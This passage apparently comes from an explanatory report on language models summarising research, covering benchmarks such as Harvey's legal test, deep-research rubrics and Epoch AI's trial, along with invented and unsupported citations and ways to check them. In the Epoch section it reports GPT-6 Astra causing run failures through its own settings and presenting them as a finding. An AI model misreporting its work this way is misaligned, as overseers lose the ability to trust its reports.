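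The combined estimate of 1.4 minutes appears in none of the studies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.7 minutes, so the supplement may do nothing. Calculating it also requires a judgment about whether to combine the third trial with the others, because that trial enrolled only people over 60. If the supplement works better in younger people, combining the trials would hide that.

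### Faithfulness to a single document

Testers usually score the faithfulness of a summary claim by claim, much as FActScore scores a long answer, but with the supplied document as the reference:

faithfulness = claims the document supports / all claims in the summary

Another language model usually does the checking. Models now do well on simple versions of this test. For example, Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews rarely contradict the pages they cite.

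The summary of the sleep studies would score 100%, because the formula does not count omissions. To measure them, someone has to decide which points a good summary should contain.

A summary can also make a slightly broader claim than its source. The third trial found that people over 60 fell asleep one minute sooner, a difference that chance could explain. A summary that says "The supplement does not help people fall asleep" drops the age group and presents an uncertain result as a general fact. A checker looking for contradictions could easily miss this error.

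*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models' summaries generalise more broadly than the original texts. Peters and Chin-Yee gave abstracts and articles from leading journals to ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, and analysed almost 5,000 summaries. Most of the models produced broader generalisations than the originals. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

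The researchers also compared models' summaries with ones that people had written. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but the figure behind this is an odds ratio of 4.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The odds of an event with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, their odds would be 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 0.54 for the models, or a rate of 35%, which is three and a half times as high. If 30% did, the models' rate would be about 67%, a little over twice as high. The difference is large either way, but "five times more likely" overstates it unless overgeneralisation was very rare in the human summaries.

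Asking the models to be accurate made their summaries less reliable. Peters told Healthcare in Europe that people may expect a more reliable summary if they ask ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies, but that the findings "prove the opposite". PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out, however, that the study tried only a few kinds of prompt. Asking the models to state who took part in each study and how uncertain the result is might work better than a general request for accuracy.

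Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether these summaries are wrong depends partly on what they are for. Scientists often write the same way. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which does not specify which patients benefit or how many. Most people who ask about statins want a general answer, and there are enough trials to support one. The same kind of sentence about a supplement tested on 50 people would be misleading. A single paper often doesn't show which case applies, so it is safer for a model summarising it to keep the qualifications.

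The audience also matters. Peters and colleagues found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A specialist may take a broad sentence as shorthand for a limited result when a patient would not. However, according to PsyPost, experts wrote the human summaries in the earlier study, so those summaries may not be typical of what people write for the public. The models might have done better in a comparison with newspaper articles.

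Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so its percentages are not estimates for the models of December 2026. In 2025, however, newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, so better scores on other tests are not good evidence that models have stopped overgeneralising.

### Working from a set of documents

Lawyers often have to combine many documents without losing any qualifications. The legal AI company Harvey released a test of this kind of work in May 2026. Each task consists of an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to produce, much as a large law firm would assign it (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey’s Legal Agent Benchmark*). In one task, the model reviews the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports which restrict a change of ownership.

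Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks of this kind, five in each of 24 areas of law. Three language models, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, check each document against a list of criteria. The score for a task is the fraction of the three models that judge every criterion to be met.

The current version also checks whether each document is faithful to the source files, but not whether its claims are true. A single material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead the reader on a substantive point, reduces the score for the task to zero. Artificial Analysis added the check in collaboration with Harvey, whose studies with legal professionals had found hallucinations to be a main factor in which documents lawyers preferred.

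The table shows some of the results as of early December 2026, all at maximum effort.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
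| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

The best model met more than 94% of the criteria but earned only about a fifth of the available points, mostly because a document has to meet all its criteria to score. If the model had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each of 27 criteria, it would meet all of them about 21% of the time (0.944²⁷). With 50 criteria, that would fall to about 6%. Real failures tend to cluster in the harder tasks, which makes the share of perfect documents higher than this calculation predicts.

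Among the models near the top of the leaderboard, Muse Spark met the most criteria but also produced the largest number of material hallucinations. If these were scattered at random over the tasks, about 19% of its reports (e^(−1.68)) would contain none, compared with 97% for Astra for Law. Muse Spark might well have come first if the reports had been judged only on whether they covered the right points.

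Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model at answering from memory on AA-Omniscience, but it made far more material hallucinations on this test than OpenAI's models. Recalling facts and staying faithful to a set of documents seem to be largely separate abilities, so neither test can replace the other.

Small differences between the lowest hallucination rates mean little. If each model did every task once, a rate of 0.03 per task is about four material hallucinations in the whole test, and 0.06 is about seven. Artificial Analysis found that the three judges hardly favoured models from their own companies, but they could share other biases because all three are language models.

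### How research agents write reports

In the legal test, the model receives the documents it needs, but a research agent also has to find them. Companies sell such agents under names like "deep research", and users typically wait several minutes or more for a long report with references.

An agent of this kind is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It reads some of the results, takes notes, and uses what it has learned to choose the next searches. When it has enough material, or reaches a limit on time or cost, it writes the report from its notes. Some systems divide this work among several models.

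All the search failures described in the previous section can affect the report, and the notes add another source of error. If the note on the large sleep trial contains only the words "small benefit", the model writing the report will have no record that chance could explain the result unless it opens the trial again. Such qualifications are easy to lose because they take up space and seldom seem important when the notes are written.

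Grading the reports is difficult because two good reports on the same question can differ in almost every sentence. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) proposes grading only a report's claims, not its writing. Its 100 test questions include requests to find every paper that used a given set of datasets and to check whether earlier papers have already explored a research idea. Graders can mark such answers fairly objectively, but the method cannot measure whether the report emphasises the right claims.

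Most newer tests use a rubric, a list of specific criteria for one question. A rubric for the sleep supplement might require a report to mention that the first study had no comparison group, to give the result of the large trial, and to conclude that any benefit is probably small. A language model usually does the marking. The overall score is often the average, over all T questions, of the share of criteria that each report meets:

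score = (1/T) × Σₜ (criteria met for question t / all criteria for question t)

Writing good criteria takes a lot of work. The *ResearchRubrics* test has more than 2,500 criteria from experts and took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or over an hour per criterion, according to its abstract. Software can do some of this work. DeepResearchBench II has 9,430 criteria based on investigative articles by experts. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) says these were extracted automatically and then given more than 400 hours of expert review, or about two and a half minutes per criterion. ResearchQA is larger still, with 21,400 questions in 75 fields and an average of about 7.5 criteria per question. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many of these come from published survey papers.

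Survey papers and investigative articles are good sources of criteria for grading reports because an expert has already decided what was important. But a report may get no credit for a well-reasoned conclusion that differs from the source's, or for citing a study published after it.

The questions in these tests may also differ from what people actually ask. *DRACO* (2026) addresses this by drawing its 100 tasks from tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's research agent. Its creators removed personal information, then filtered and adapted the requests. The tasks span ten fields and call for sources from 40 countries. Experts helped produce the rubrics, which cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citation quality.

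DRACO's tasks are probably more realistic than ones an expert invents for a test, but Perplexity created DRACO and sells one of the products that such tests compare. People who chose Perplexity may ask different questions from those who use other agents. The choice of judge can also affect the scores, so Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a list of published results, includes notes on the grading model.

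A more basic weakness of averaging over criteria is that a report can score well while failing the criteria that matter most. A report on the sleep supplement could meet 18 of 20 criteria by describing the first two studies in detail, and fail only the two about the large trial and the conclusion. It would mislead the reader despite scoring 90%. Giving the important criteria more weight would help, but a report can still meet every criterion and leave its main finding until page 12. Longer reports also have an advantage, because they have room to cover more of the criteria.

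*DRBench Pro* (2026) tries to measure coverage in a more structured way by arranging the facts needed for a question in a tree, with related facts along each branch. A judge marks the report, and software then combines the marks from the bottom of the tree upwards into two scores. Breadth measures how many directions of research the report covers, and depth measures how far it follows each chain of related facts. A report that names 20 studies without examining any of them should therefore get a high breadth score and a low depth score. Neither score directly measures whether the report weighed the evidence sensibly.

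### Literature reviews

The best-known comparison between a model and experts on scientific literature comes from *OpenScholar* (2024), which *Nature* published in revised form in February 2026. OpenScholar, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, searches a very large collection of scientific papers and writes an answer with citations. The researchers ran it with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small model with 8 billion weights they trained themselves.

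Sixteen scientists from fields including computer science, physics and biomedicine compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 that experts had written to the same questions. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a small model. If each expert answer counts as one comparison, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so OpenScholar was roughly level with the experts when it used the small model and clearly ahead when it used GPT-4o.

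ChatGPT's answers won only 31% of their comparisons with the experts' answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. This suggests most of OpenScholar's advantage came from finding and reading the right papers. ChatGPT also invented many of its references, which the next section covers.

The scientists seem to have preferred OpenScholar mainly because its answers contained more information. Times Higher Education reports that its answers averaged 1,447 words in one version and 706 in the other, compared with 424 for the experts. The experts might have won more often if they had written as much, or if OpenScholar had been limited to 424 words and had to choose what to leave out. Selecting what matters is a large part of synthesis, and this comparison hardly tested it. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers emphasise that such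 systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

An answer of a few hundred words is also much easier to write than a systematic review, which doctors and health agencies use to decide on treatments. Reviewers screen all the search results, often thousands, for studies that meet fixed requirements. They then extract data from each study and draw a conclusion, often by calculating a combined result.

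A model's accuracy at one of these steps is a poor guide to its accuracy at the next. In the sleep example, a model that missed the large trial during screening would have found two of the three studies, but the estimated benefit would be 12 minutes instead of 1.4 because only one trial with a placebo would remain. The effects of data extraction errors vary just as much. Copying the small trial's result as 21 minutes instead of 12 would raise the combined result only to about 1.8 minutes, while copying the large trial's result as 10 minutes instead of 1 would raise it to about 10.

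A tester should therefore report results for screening, data extraction and conclusions separately, along with how much each error changed the conclusion. Finding 95% of the eligible studies may be good enough if the missing ones are small, but dangerous if they include the largest. OpenScholar's win rates are for finished answers, so they can't be used to tell which of these steps a model does reliably.

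### Epoch AI's trial of its own work

In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work. It graded them by the standards it applies to people, so the test is especially relevant to anyone who wants to give a model a whole piece of research.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

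In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment.

In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own settings had caused them. The 22% figure was correct, so checking the report against the data would not have revealed the error. Somebody would have had to ask why the runs had failed.

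Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had difficulty picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference limits how much a model can improve a report by reviewing it, because it may not recognise a better version. It is also a reason to be cautious about tests in which language models compare whole reports. Checking one criterion at a time, as the judges in the legal test do, leaves less room for such preferences.

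Models did better on some tasks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor. Before the first round, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The trial is small and uses one organisation's standards. With about a dozen tasks and one attempt at each, luck could move a model's average by several points. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, which would be very fast progress if the tasks and grading were the same. Every model failed every task, which is harder to attribute to luck.

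### Have models caught up with people?

The case that they have is fairly strong, at least for parts of this work. Scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to experts' answers, even though it used GPT-4o, which is now far out of date. In the Vals AI test described earlier, AI tools scored higher than lawyers on legal research questions. Models are also fast and cheap. Astra for Law costs about $7 per task on the Harvey test, which would pay for only a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

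These comparisons measure something different from the tests on which models do badly. OpenScholar had to beat a short answer by one expert, whereas Epoch's trial and the Harvey test require a model to meet a fixed standard, which it can narrowly miss. A model can beat the average expert's quick answer and still fall short of what an employer would accept, because an employer can send a person's work back for corrections.

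Hong and colleagues argue that work that meets 65% of the requirements may be worth much less than 65% of its full value, because somebody still has to find and fix each mistake. A lawyer can quickly add a missing section, but may have to reread the contract to find one false statement about it. A low rate of material hallucinations could therefore save more time than a few extra percentage points on the criteria.

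The fixed standards may also make people look better than they are. The Harvey leaderboard has no scores for lawyers, and a junior lawyer's first draft would probably also fail at least one criterion on many of the tasks. If lawyers scored 30% under the same rules, a model that scored 21% would look much closer to replacing them than if they scored 80%.

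## Invented references and unsupported citations

Readers can use a model's citations to check its claims, but only if the cited sources exist and contain those claims. Models often invent publications or get their details wrong when they answer without search. With search, they mostly cite real pages, but many of those pages don't support what the model writes.

### Four kinds of error

The largest of the three made-up sleep trials from the previous section found a difference of only one minute, which chance could explain. In this example, Moreau, Lind and Okafor published it in 2021 as "A sleep supplement in adults over 60". A model writing about the supplement could make four kinds of citation error.

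| Error | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | Moreau and Haas showed in "Lasting benefits of a sleep supplement" (2022) that the effect continues for a year. | There is no such paper. |
| False details | Moreau, Stern and Bianchi found a difference of one minute in "A sleep supplement in adults over 60" (2021). | The paper is real, but Stern and Bianchi did not write it. |
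| Unsupported claim | Moreau, Lind and Okafor found that the supplement helps older people fall asleep. | The paper is real, but it found no clear effect. |
| Wrong source | The trial with 50 participants found a difference of one minute. | The number is right, but it comes from the larger trial. |

A reader can catch the invented work by searching for its title and the false authors by checking the paper's database record, but has to read the source to catch the other two errors. When a correct number is credited to the wrong trial, a reader who looks it up will find 12 minutes instead of one and may reject a true claim.

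### Why models invent publications

Without search, a model writes a reference from parametric memory, one token at a time. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique and got a nonexistent one called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Some of the author names, the start of the title and the journal seem to come from different real publications.

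The singleton bound does not readily explain such inventions, because it concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. Most publications appear several times, for example on the author's website, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in their *Nature* paper and suggest that poor representation could be the cause. Unlike a database, a neural network has no separate record for each paper, so it can combine one paper's title with another paper's authors. The small chances of error in each field also add up, because one wrong field makes the whole reference wrong.

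The *Nature* paper offers this explanation as a possibility but does not test it. The best indirect evidence comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), in which nine open models generated about 108,000 computer science references. When asked for 15 references at a time, the most accurate model got 40% of the titles right, but only 13% of the author lists and 8% of whole references. The researchers then trained probes on that model's internal states to detect errors in each part of a reference. The probes worked well on the part they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but hardly better than chance on the others. These results fit the idea that the model handles the parts of a reference separately, but they don't show that this causes the errors.

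Another explanation is that most publications appear more than once in the training data, but still too rarely for a model to learn their details. Niimi checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some false details, and 17 matched nothing. Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references, and the model reproduced papers with more than about 1,200 citations almost word for word. Few papers are cited that often. More repetition also helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Niimi's sample is small, and citation counts are only a rough guide to what is in the training data, but insufficient repetition probably explains much of the problem. None of these papers separates its effect from that of poor representation, which would require keeping the number of mentions fixed and changing only how a model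 represents the records.

Post-training may lead to more invented references by teaching models to cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without internet access. It found that the 2026 models cited far more works than the 2025 ones, and that the number of invented references per answer rose in all four pairs of models. The paper conjectures that developers train newer models to search and cite, and that the models keep citing even when they have no search tool.

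### How often references from memory are wrong

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025, apparently from memory. They looked up all 176 references in several databases. GPT-4o had invented 35 of them, or 20%, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. Altogether, 56% were invented or contained errors, though the researchers put the figure at "nearly two-thirds" in their abstract.

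GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on major depression, 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have published far more about depression, so this also fits the idea that repetition helps. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In the OpenScholar study described in the previous section, GPT-4o without search invented 78 to 90% of its citations, probably because the questions were about more specialised research.

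The largest test of newer models is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching. Software looked for each title in four indexes, and people reviewed the possible matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the researchers could not find, and 15% were correct in every field they checked. For the five models released in 2026, these shares were 35% and 32%.

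The table shows some of the better models. A reference is identifiable if the paper exists and the reference's DOI or PubMed number, which databases use to identify papers, leads to it.

| Model | Identifiable | Authors right, among identifiable references | Right in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 29% | 20% |
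| All 26 models | 31% | 52% | 15% |

Among the identifiable references, the journal and year were nearly always right. The typical error was to give the correct first author and invent the co-authors, so a reader who checks only the first author will miss it.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time, and 21% of the references it did give were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13%. Opus 4.8 was therefore less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to respond to a request with an invented reference, even though a larger share of the references it gave were invented.

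Models were told to give a complete reference, which made the test harsh because it may have discouraged them from declining. The scoring was lenient, since any real paper counted even if it didn't support the passage. The newest model tested came out in May 2026, so there are no figures for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Language models leave details out of references as well as inventing them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on writing bibliography entries, and missing information was the main error for all three. Gemini got 89% of individual fields right but only 54% of entries entirely right.

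### Real sources that do not support the claim

A system that searches for documents can copy references from them, which largely prevents invented references. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical tool that works this way, and confirmed none as invented. The study did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's answers.

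General assistants sometimes invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models and agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that 5 to 18% of the cited addresses did not open. The researchers counted these addresses as invented if the Internet Archive had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3 to 13% of the cited addresses were invented, although some may have been real pages that the archive never saved. Google's research agent had the highest rate, 13%, and OpenAI's had 3.5%.

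Unsupported citations are much more common than invented references. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a test that compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. The unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers, because if they had been spread at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported (0.7⁵).

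In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on research reports by 14 models. Software matched each sentence to its citation and opened the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
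| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The last column, which the paper calls "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited pages support the claims, so a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't mention it. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. The low scores therefore overstate the problem somewhat, but a working link to a relevant page is still weak evidence for a claim.

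When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They blame information overload. Another possible reason is that models make fewer and simpler claims when they have read only one or two pages.

A citation may also support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations by three open models that worked as biomedical research agents. All of the cited identifiers existed, but only 37% of the papers fully supported the claim, while 47% supported part of it and 16% were the wrong paper. When a different language model judged the citations, the share of wrong papers was 11%, so such figures depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues found that in Google's AI Overviews, too, missing support is more common than contradiction.

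Some of these errors begin before the model writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces them through three open multi-agent research systems. An agent may add a claim that is in none of its sources, rely on notes that have already lost their citations, or cite only some of the sources behind a claim. Changes based on these findings substantially improved the systems' citations.

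### What has reached courts and journals

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, as Rao and colleagues recount. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, which can include only cases where someone noticed the problem and the court mentioned it.

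Invented references have also passed peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at the main US conference on computing education rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

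Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarise these results in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

Using a different method, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a much higher figure of about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. They checked the references in 2.5 million papers and measured the share whose titles they could not find. They then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT, which reflects typing errors and gaps in the databases.

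Both studies cover PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, so they can be compared. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references there were invented in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is 14 per 100 papers. The *Lancet* audit's figures for 2025 imply only about 0.3 per 100 papers, roughly 40 times fewer. The audit could detect an invented reference only if the reference had an identifier that belonged to another work, so it must have missed many. The higher estimate may include real works that databases don't cover, if authors have begun to cite more of them. The rise is well established, but its size is very uncertain.

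Software errors can also inflate the reported rate of invented references. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after reading the references from the authors' source files instead of from PDFs. Of 9,012 references, 13 (0.14%) were invented. The original software had damaged valid identifiers and had failed to read any references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references.

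None of these counts measures how often models invent references, because an author may ask for 20, delete the five that don't exist and publish the rest. Nobody knows how many published references came from a model, and some invented ones may come from deliberate fraud. Tests such as the one by Topaz and colleagues measure what models produce before anybody checks it, while audits measure what remains afterwards, so a rate of 55% in a test doesn't contradict a rate well under 1% in an audit.

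### Why readers miss invented references

Invented references usually look right. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that those in the *Lancet* audit were on the correct topic, in the correct format and credited to real researchers. Familiar names may make them more convincing. When Zhao and colleagues could match the names on an invented reference to real people, those people had published 69% more papers than the researchers named on comparable real references.

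Checking that a reference's link works may not reveal that the reference is invented. In the test by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o gave identifiers for 33 of the references it invented, and 21 of those identifiers led to real but unrelated articles.

Reviewers seldom check references. Even before language models, about a quarter of the references in medical journals contained errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv, a large archive of preprints, get past its moderators. When they traced preprints from another archive to their published journal versions, 85% of the invented references remained.

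### How to check a citation

The checks below start with the quickest and catch different errors.

1. Open the DOI or other identifier, and make sure that it leads to the work named in the reference.
2. If there is no identifier, search for the exact title in more than one database. Failure to find it is a warning, not proof, because databases have gaps.
3. Compare the full author list, year and journal with the database record. If anything differs, copy the whole record instead of correcting the model's version.
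4. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim. Compare who took part, how large the effect was and how certain the authors were.
5. If the passage credits the claim to another work, check that work too.

Software can do much of the first three steps, but not yet reliably. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 were invented or had other problems.

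| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Good references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker caught nearly every problem but also flagged half of the good references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 in every 10,000 references in PubMed Central are invented. At that rate, RefChecker would catch about 26 of the 27 and wrongly flag about 5,000 good references, so an editor would have to check nearly 200 warnings to find each invented reference. Many false alarms come from misread PDFs, so the tools should do better with clean reference lists.

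Automatic checks can also miss references that mix real and false details. İlter found a reference to Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, that had the correct identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A tool that checks only whether the identifier works would accept it. İlter's automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of nine such references, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

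Checking web addresses is easier. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link opens, and the models used it to correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but often repeated the same bad addresses.

A link can work even if the page doesn't support the claim. A language model can compare the page with the claim, but the different verdicts in *OpenBioRQ* show that its judgment isn't final. The model also needs the relevant passage, which may be behind a paywall or deep in a long document. For a claim that matters, such as a drug dose or a legal precedent, a person still has to read the passage.
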